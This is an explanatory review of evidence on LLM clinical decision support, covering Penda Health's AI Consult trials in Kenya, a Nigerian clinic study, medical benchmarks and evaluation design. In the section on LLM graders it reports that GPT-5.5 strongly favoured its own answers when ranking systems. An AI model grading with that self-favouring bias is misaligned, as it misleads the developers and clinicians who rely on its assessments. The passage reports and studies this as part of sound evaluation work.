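Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In January 2025 Penda gave half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red pop-up but can overrule it.

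*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without, across 39,849 visits. (The two groups in its tables add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

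Most of this gain came after Penda's managers began promoting the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed staff members to promote the tool, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its output.

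Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better. This relative fall of about 12% is similar to the fall in treatment errors, but it could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no outcome data.

Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading proxy. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may be content to leave with a drug whether or not they need it, so fewer outside visits don't necessarily mean better care.

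The error ratings also have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than by chance (kappa scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the raters judged care entirely from the records, and the tool changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group.

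When GPT-4.1 did the rating instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to pass one OpenAI model's checks, and another OpenAI model then rated those notes.

OpenAI also funded the study and chose the physicians on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten of the others worked for Penda. These ties were a good reason for a more independent trial, though they don't make the result wrong.

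### The randomised trial at Penda

That trial began four days after the earlier study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. This is a cluster-randomised trial, because each clinician's patients are assigned to a group together, as a cluster. Randomising patients individually would have been a problem, because clinicians could have used what they learned from the tool when treating patients assigned to care without it.

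Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as death, a missed diagnosis or a harmful delay in referral. Two physicians from a panel of six independently reviewed each possible failure without knowing whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

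| | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 | 17 | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
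| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The last two rows come from the panel's ratings of 2,000 records, and they are the clearest gains in the trial. But the researchers also checked specific decisions, and found no clear difference between the groups in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. The results would also look like this, though, if part of the gain was in the notes rather than in the care.

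The confidence interval for treatment failure runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one extra caused. The result isn't statistically significant, so it is compatible with no effect without proving that there is none. A very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

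### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it. The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, in favour of working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example:

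| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool's group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

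The groups at Penda were just as uneven at some clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, while Zimmerman contributed 401 without and 1,088 with. The trial's statistical model allowed for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so a few clinicians with many patients and many failures would have less influence on the adjusted ratio than on the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

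The reported estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the overall average, so most of the estimates would favour the same side anyway.

The number of treatment failures rose slightly, but the adjusted statistical model estimated that the odds of failure would be 23% lower for comparable patients. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, which is easy to misread as a drop in the number of failures.

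### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in fewer than a fifth of cases:

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel thought the response justified | Panel thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
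| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician had rejected at least part of the advice. Under-reliance was a much bigger problem here than automation bias. The panel may have been a little harsh, since its members weren't in the room and had no patient waiting, but clinicians still left a lot of sound advice unused.

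*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of the previous version of AI Consult, was less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of them. The reviewers considered 115 of the LLM's responses potentially harmful, and clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of those (58%). The two percentages aren't entirely comparable, because many of the consultations with no changes may have needed none. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. But if clinicians are no better at rejecting bad advice than good advice, encouraging them to follow more advice will lead them to follow more of both kinds.

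### A study in which the judges had met the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether judges who have only the record reach the same verdict as physicians who have examined the patient. They worked with 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient's visit had four stages:

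1. A health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

No patient received care based on the LLM's advice, so the study can't measure patient outcomes. But it shows in unusual detail how the advice affected clinicians' decisions.

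The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41% in response to the advice. In 95% of encounters, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement in the plans. Their ratings cover only about 450 patients because a software error had disrupted the random order of the plans in the first weeks. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while clinically useless tests rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The LLM may also have prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

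Three academic physicians then reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients, with two reviewers per patient. This table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients.

| Change after the LLM's advice | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
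| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant for the academic reviewers, and none was for the on-site physicians.

This is the best direct evidence that record review can make an LLM look better than it is, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers had picked the 59 patients because the on-site physicians considered the original plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans, so these patients don't represent the rest. With so few patients, the 12-point gap between the two sets of judges over "any error" could just about be due to chance.

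The academic reviewers may also have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM's advice had changed the plan. The academic reviewers had more training and may have known more about the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. We would need to follow the patients for a long time to find out who was right.

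### How better notes can look like better care

Suppose two clinicians each hear crackles in a child's chest, diagnose pneumonia and prescribe the same antibiotic. One records only "cough and fever". The other, prompted by the software, also records the crackles and the child's breathing rate. A reviewer could reasonably judge the diagnosis unsupported in the first record and correct in the second, although both children received the same care.

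The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A clinician who never listens to a child's chest may write a tidy note that fits a common cold. If the child has pneumonia, neither the reviewer nor the LLM can tell, because both work from the same note. So record review is least able to detect the LLM's errors when they come from missing information.

A fuller note helps the next clinician who sees the patient, and a prompt to record the breathing rate may lead someone to measure it. In the study by Korom and colleagues, a typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The extra time may have gone into examining patients, typing, or both. Reviewers can judge some things well from a record, such as whether an antibiotic was prescribed for an illness that doesn't need one. Their ratings are hardest to interpret when a tool changes both the care and the record of it, as AI Consult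 does.

Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests, whose results don't depend on how well anyone writes. They offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection, then checked which tests the health workers had planned.

- For malaria, the LLM's advice led health workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive.
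- For anaemia, they added 27 tests, of which one was positive.
- For urinary tract infection, they added 15 tests, of which one was positive.

Dropping the malaria tests saved money in a dry season when few people had the disease. The extra anaemia tests were less successful. About 11% of the adults the researchers screened were anaemic, so the LLM seems to have been no better than broad screening at choosing whom to test, although 27 tests are too few to be sure. The advice had no clear effect on whether patients would have received the right treatment for any of the three conditions.

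The on-site physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to be anaemic, so they were an imperfect standard.

The LLM had advised the health worker to confirm that the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug.

### How well health workers filtered the advice

Developers often rely on the clinician to catch an LLM's mistakes. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by having another LLM, GPT-5, compare each piece of advice with the plan of the physician who had seen the patient. The advice contained an average of 3.8 recommended changes to the health worker's plan per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

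Health workers barely distinguished helpful changes from unhelpful ones. They followed 37% of the changes that would have brought them closer and 34% of those that would have taken them further away. They did better with prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful changes and 35% of the unhelpful ones. With laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%.

A recommendation that differs from the physician's plan isn't always wrong, and GPT-5 may have misjudged some recommendations. But these health workers had been told to treat the LLM's feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, and the people who would benefit most from advice may often be the least able to judge it.

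### Why didn't patients clearly benefit?

The simplest explanation is that the advice had no effect on health. The Kenyan trial can't rule this out, and the Nigerian study makes it more plausible because it suggests that an LLM can change many plans without improving them much. But the two systems differed. Penda had spent months adapting its tool to local guidelines and working conditions, and its panel approved of most of the red-alert advice.

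There were also very few treatment failures to prevent. The difficulty was that Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. They say that failures were rarer than they had expected, but the 2.0% in the comparison group is exactly the rate they had planned for.

The earlier study suggests that the tool was never likely to halve treatment failures. Suppose that every treatment failure at Penda resulted from a treatment error, and that the tool prevented 13% of those errors. If the prevented errors were as dangerous as the others, failures would fall by 13%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. Many failures have other causes, so the actual fall would probably be smaller. It could be larger only if the tool was especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors, which the red alerts are meant to do. Bilal Mateen, one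 of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The same comparison shows that errors in the record are only loosely related to short-term outcomes. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Either most of these errors don't matter much within two weeks, or the physicians were strict about what they counted as an error.

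Some benefits take much longer than two weeks to appear. NPR describes a four-month-old boy whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. A 14-day follow-up could easily miss the value of that alert, just as it would miss a stroke that blood pressure tablets prevented ten years later. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is an example of the kind of benefit the trial couldn't count.

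Another part of the explanation is probably that clinicians didn't use some of the advice. The trial offered them no extra incentives to follow the tool, whereas effects in the earlier study were largest after Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians. More coaching might produce a larger effect if the advice is good. It might have achieved nothing at the Nigerian clinics, where more than a third of the recommendations pointed away from the physician's plan.

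Missing information seems to matter less than one might expect. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' descriptions of their patients with the physicians' descriptions and ran the LLM again. Its recommendations about laboratory tests improved, but the total number of helpful recommendations hardly changed. The LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. The physicians' notes may also have been incomplete, so this test doesn't rule out missing information as a cause.

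The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. In mid-2024, clinicians used the previous version of AI Consult in 47% of consultations across all 16 clinics. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the newer version gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests that they were learning from it. If the comparison group had learned in the same way, the difference between the groups would understate what the tool can do for clinicians who have never used such a tool. Before Penda had an LLM, an earlier rule-based system and other quality work had also raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90%, so a clinic with lower standards might have more to gain.

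Of these explanations, a small real effect and too few failures to detect it best fit the Kenyan results, though the tool may have had no effect. A clinic might reasonably use it anyway. The LLM cost about 4 cents per patient, so if it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each one costs about $8 to prevent. That figure leaves out the engineering, the coaching and the clinicians' time. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. The case for using AI Consult at Penda therefore depends partly on its low price, and the same evidence would give a hospital less reason to buy an expensive system.

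## Can more realistic benchmarks replace studies of care?

More realistic benchmarks can't yet replace studies of care. They measure what a system writes, while the benefit to patients also depends on what people do with it. But benchmarks have advantages over trials, and they are enough for some decisions.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap and fast. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 LLMs 3,076 medical questions over two days in September, at a cost of $60.60 for the 12 main models. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult followed more than 9,000 patients, but its results still didn't show whether the tool prevented treatment failures.

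A trial's results may also come out after its model has been replaced, whereas anyone can test a new model on an existing set of questions the day the model is released. The British study of people using LLMs for medical advice was published in 2026, when its three LLMs were already several generations old.

A model can fail a benchmark without hurting anyone. In *CardioBench*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The best model scored about 20 out of 100. Hospitals don't need a trial to know that these models shouldn't read ECGs on their own.

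### From exam questions to patients' records

Medical benchmarks now resemble clinical work much more than the early exam questions did. The table gives recent top scores for four benchmarks. The MedQA score comes from tests run by Nananukul and Kejriwal, and the HealthBench Professional score comes from LLM Reference, a website that tracks models. The other two scores come from *CardioBench* and *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

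| Benchmark | Material | Score | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 four-option questions from the US licensing exam | Share answered correctly | 94.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, September 2026) |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' conversations with an LLM, plus physician-written rubrics | Rubric points, adjusted for length | 60.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| CardioBench | 2,263 heart-care tasks, mostly open-ended, from one Shanghai hospital's data | Mostly key points covered and overall quality | 62.6 out of 100 (GPT-5.4) |
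| LiveClin | 1,407 recent case reports, with 6,605 ten-option questions | Share of cases with every question right | 35.7% (models from 2025 or earlier) |

MedQA is now too easy to separate the best models. The top four in September had overlapping confidence intervals, and all beat the human expert score of 87%. The answer options also help models a lot. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA and two similar benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Random guessing among four options would account for about 12 of those 31 points. Some of the rest may come from strict marking, because a question about the best next step can have several reasonable answers without the options.

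OpenAI's HealthBench uses realistic health conversations instead. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, its rubrics cover qualities such as accuracy, safety, communication and whether the answer directs people to care when they need it. Each rubric is a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. Suppose a reply about chest pain can earn 8 points for advising an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain started, but loses 6 for suggesting an antacid first. A reply that suggests an antacid first, then advises an ambulance, but never asks when the pain started gets 2 of the 11 available points, or 18%.

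The Professional version of HealthBench is harder, and in about a third of its examples physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who introduced it, also had physicians answer every task, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than the physicians. But a physician who writes a short, sensible reply may lose rubric points without giving worse care. Scores from different companies also aren't always comparable. For instance, LLM Reference warns against comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 60.5 with the HealthBench scores that Anthropic publishes.

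Broad task suites, such as Stanford's MedHELM, test many kinds of clinical work. Another suite, BRIDGE, has 87 tasks, from triage to billing, based on real clinical data in nine languages. Its main finding, according to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, is that even the strongest of the 95 LLMs tested were unreliable on everyday clinical documentation. *BRIDGE* (2025) also reports that most medical LLMs did worse than their general-purpose counterparts, partly because their developers had started from older models and trained them on research papers rather than patient records. A hospital can use such a suite to learn that a model good at one task is poor at another, which it could not learn from a single exam score.

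CardioBench goes deeper into one specialty. Sixteen cardiology physicians wrote the reference answers and broke them into key points, and two senior cardiologists checked the work. For open-ended tasks, one score is the share of key points that the answer covers, and another is an LLM's judgement of its overall quality. In emergency treatment, the average answer scored 86.8 for quality but covered only 34.8% of the key points. An answer can evidently sound right to an LLM and still leave out most of what the cardiologists wanted. (The combined score for this task, 60.8, is the plain average of the two, although the paper describes a formula that gives more weight to the key points.)

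The same benchmark shows that a low score can result from a flaw in the test. On its five-option ethics questions, the seven LLMs averaged 17.3%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Li, Bian and colleagues say that the answer key needs checking before drawing strong conclusions. They are right, because it would be strange if seven models that do well on other tasks all knew nothing about medical ethics.

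LiveClin tests models on patient cases that run from the first visit to long-term care. An LLM turns each published case report into three to six questions, which physicians check. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly, so a score of 35.7% is better than it sounds. With an average of 4.7 questions per case, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would get about 35% of the cases right if its errors were random. Senior physicians did better than every model on a sample of 100 cases, but the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is out of date. OpenAI's o3 ranked near the top, but it also wrote the questions, which is a reason not to trust the exact ranking.

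### Has the model seen the questions before?

Test-set leakage happens when benchmark questions get into a model's training data. The model can then repeat an answer from that data instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new patients. MedQA is especially exposed because its questions are public and many websites have copied them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for leakage by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If memory caused that whole difference, removing its effect would lower a top model's score by only about 2 points (a quarter of 7.4).

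That figure could be too high or too low. A model may reconstruct a question from unusual options without having seen it, and easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. But a model may have memorized the answer to a question that it can't reproduce. Still, the models couldn't reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the score.

LiveClin tries to prevent the problem by replacing all of its cases every six months. In a pilot study, GPT-5 got 45.0% of cases right when they were published before its training data ended and nearly 10 points fewer when they were published afterwards. This drop is much larger than 2 points partly because a case counts as right only if every question in it is answered correctly. If errors were random, accuracy on individual questions would have fallen from about 84% to 80%. Some of the drop may also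 come from medical knowledge too new for GPT-5 to have learned, which is a real weakness in the model and not a fault in the test.

Wang and colleagues estimate that each update takes about 11 days and costs $53,500, most of it for quality checks. This is far more than running MedQA requires, but very little compared with most trials.

### LLMs as graders

Having physicians grade open-ended answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use another LLM. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. LLM graders can favour the first of two answers, the longer one, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Evaluators can reduce these biases by shuffling the answers, hiding which model wrote them and averaging scores from several graders. In studies that compared LLM graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate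 to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

An LLM seems to grade well when it has a correct answer to check against. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether free-text answers matched the exam key and whether reconstructed questions matched the originals. A human expert checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

Grading is harder without an answer key. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and three LLMs to compare the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The LLMs generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. On a scale from 1 (the same ranking) to −1 (the reverse), Gemini 3.1 Pro's average agreement with the physicians was 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.27 and GPT-5.5's was −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured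 its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Combining the three LLMs' judgements didn't help much, and their agreement with the physicians was −0.07.

The figures are imprecise because there were only four systems to rank, so swapping two neighbours changes this measure by a third of a point. But a developer who had relied on GPT-5.5 as the only grader would have badly misjudged GPT-5.5 itself.

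### General LLMs against clinical tools

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues in which the benchmarks and the clinicians agreed. They tested three general LLMs and two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions from each benchmark:

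| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA is three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench is much larger. But *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a panel of three LLMs graded the answers, and that the journal's reviewers worried that leaked questions would favour the general models.

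The researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Three clinicians from a group of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. The clinicians also preferred the general LLMs, and rated the clinical tools about as highly as the AI summaries in Google Search. The general models therefore did better on exam scores, rubric scores and expert opinion.

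OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged a conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked to use its software in their own medical AI and the company had refused. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as the journal required.

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result. In their study, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 real queries, and OpenEvidence did better than Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on accuracy, usefulness and three other measures. For accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, with the rest tied.

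The two studies may disagree because each took its real queries from the winning side's own users. Vishwanath and colleagues used queries from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng and colleagues used queries from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is the choice for looking up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

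The source of the queries can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues' physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 questions from HealthBench, though by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues also tested newer GPT and Claude models, and their physicians compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one alone. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, who don't work for the company, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Length probably mattered too, because every system tended to win on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter.

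The *Nature Medicine* study is good evidence against assuming that a medical product gives better answers than a general LLM. It also shows that benchmark scores can agree with clinicians' preferences, at least when the gap is large. Neither study tested whether doctors make better decisions with one tool than with the other, or whether their patients do better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in either study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

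### What can a better benchmark fix?

Deborah Raji and colleagues have argued in *NEJM AI* that medical exams are a distraction. In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji says that the less a test resembles how people will use a system, the harder it is to see how the system will fail. Exam questions don't test an LLM on summarising a conversation or writing a prescription, and they leave out what nurses and other staff know. Raji recommends collecting real queries from pilot projects, asking experts how they actually work and having people try to make the system fail.

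Newer benchmarks address much of the criticism that exams are unrealistic. CardioBench uses hospital data, HealthBench Professional includes deliberate attacks, and others grade errors by the harm they could do. If realism were the only problem, benchmarks might soon be good enough to replace trials.

More realistic benchmarks won't replace studies of care, because they address only the task assumptions that Raman and colleagues distinguish from outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about the conversation itself, so an evaluator can check them by comparing a sample of real conversations with the benchmark's. If patients write shorter and vaguer messages than the doctors who wrote the test, the developer can add similar messages to the next version. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, and even a realistic transcript doesn't show whether the user followed the advice or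 whether following it helped.

Raman and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that states these assumptions. The designers describe the test once, and anyone thinking of using a system then compares the description with their own setting. Here is a card for CardioBench's emergency questions, filled in for an invented hospital that wants an LLM to advise junior doctors:

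| Question | Assumption | CardioBench | Does it hold at this hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Cardiology physicians, from one Shanghai hospital's data | Partly. Junior doctors will describe their own patients, in a hurry. |
| Is the information complete? | Task | Yes, enough to answer the question | No. Some test results arrive later. |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No. The doctors can ask follow-up questions. |
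| Is the LLM's answer treated as the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. A doctor decides. |
| What counts as success? | Outcome | Key points covered, and overall quality | No. The hospital wants faster treatment and fewer deaths. |

A better benchmark could deal with the first three rows. Its designers could use junior doctors' own descriptions, provide test results only on request, and allow several messages. For the last two rows, the hospital has to watch doctors use the system and find out what happens to their patients.

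Raman and colleagues argue that all of this doesn't take too much work, because a few samples of real use are enough to test the task assumptions. That seems optimistic for rare emergencies, which a few samples may not include. They also admit that nobody has tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions, and that some assumptions don't fit neatly into either group. But filling in the card takes minutes, and it would stop a hospital from treating a score of 61 for emergency treatment as a forecast of how its own patients will do.

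### Decisions a benchmark can settle alone

A benchmark is enough when the system's output is what the user needs. The clearest case is counting diagnoses in old records for research, provided the benchmark's records resemble the ones to be counted.

A benchmark score can be enough to reject a system. Suppose a hospital has to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in the building. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, so the hospital can rule out Llama without involving patients. But it should first read some of the questions Llama got wrong, since the ethics questions in CardioBench show that the test may be at fault.

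When models have similar scores, buyers can choose by price. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 1.5 points below the best model and cost about a seventh as much to run. Few buyers would pay the difference to gain 1.5 points on a similar task.

A high score can justify testing a system in a trial and help decide which of several systems to test, but it can't show whether patients or clinicians should rely on the system's advice.

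A benchmark score could become a reliable proxy for patient outcomes, as blood pressure is for strokes. If trials of several systems showed that higher scores on some benchmark went with fewer treatment failures, a hospital could reasonably use that benchmark to judge the next system. So far, too few trials have measured patient outcomes for anyone to check this.

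## How should an evaluation be designed for a particular use?

An evaluation should start from a decision made in the course of care and measure whether the system improves that decision or its results. A hospital can test the system first on old records, then on live cases, then with a few supervised users, and finally in a controlled trial. It can stop at any stage if the system proves inadequate. A system that advises patients or prepares treatment orders has to pass more of these stages than one that counts diagnoses for research.

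### The plan

Take system A again, the invented program that flags radiology reports describing a lung nodule in need of follow-up. Before testing it, a hospital might write this plan:

| Question | Answer for system A |
|---|---|
| Who is the end user? | The nurse who books follow-up scans |
| Which decision should improve? | Whether to book a scan, and how soon |
| What happens without the system? | Staff read the radiologists' letters and book scans for 140 of every 200 patients who need one |
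| What is the primary measure? | The share of patients with a nodule who have their scan on time |
| Which harms could follow? | Needless scans, extra work for the nurse, and missed patients if staff stop reading the letters |

An evaluation should compare the system's flags with current practice, because recall alone doesn't show how many more patients the system could help. System A flags 180 of the 200 patients, a recall of 90%, but staff already book scans for 140 of the 200. The system could add as few as 40 patients, if its flags include all 140, or as many as 60, if they include everyone staff overlook.

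The comparison group should be able to use whatever people would otherwise use. The British study of patients did this by letting the control group search the web, but the Spanish study of family doctors didn't allow search engines.

The plan needs a single primary measure because, when there are many, some can appear to improve by chance. If researchers test a system that has no effect on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the 5% level. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring a relevant primary endpoint and safety, and justifying any other outcomes in relation to the primary one. A hospital should track harms separately, since faster follow-up for some patients could come with needless scans for others.

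### Four stages of testing

Each stage costs more than the one before and answers a question that cheaper tests can't.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it can't show | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local records | A system that misreads this hospital's notes | Whether it works on live cases | It misses too many patients, especially in difficult cases |
| Silent mode | A system that fails on live data or raises too many alerts | How staff would respond | Accuracy falls, or the output arrives after the decision |
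| Supervised pilot | Frequent harm, or a design that users can't work with | Rare harm, or a benefit over usual care | A serious harm occurs, or users ignore the output |
| Controlled trial | A large benefit or a large harm, if it has enough patients | Small, rare or delayed effects | Harm is clear, or the likely benefit is too small to justify the cost |

The hospital should set its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise a team that has spent a year building a system may find reasons to accept whatever score the system gets.

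In silent mode, the system runs on live cases, but nobody who could act on its output sees it. This can reveal problems that tests on complete, stored records miss, because a live record may still lack an important note when the clinician has to decide. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent run can also estimate how many alerts a system will raise and how well it works for different groups of patients. If the nurse can deal with five flags a day and system A would raise twelve, the hospital can find this out before any flags reach the nurse.

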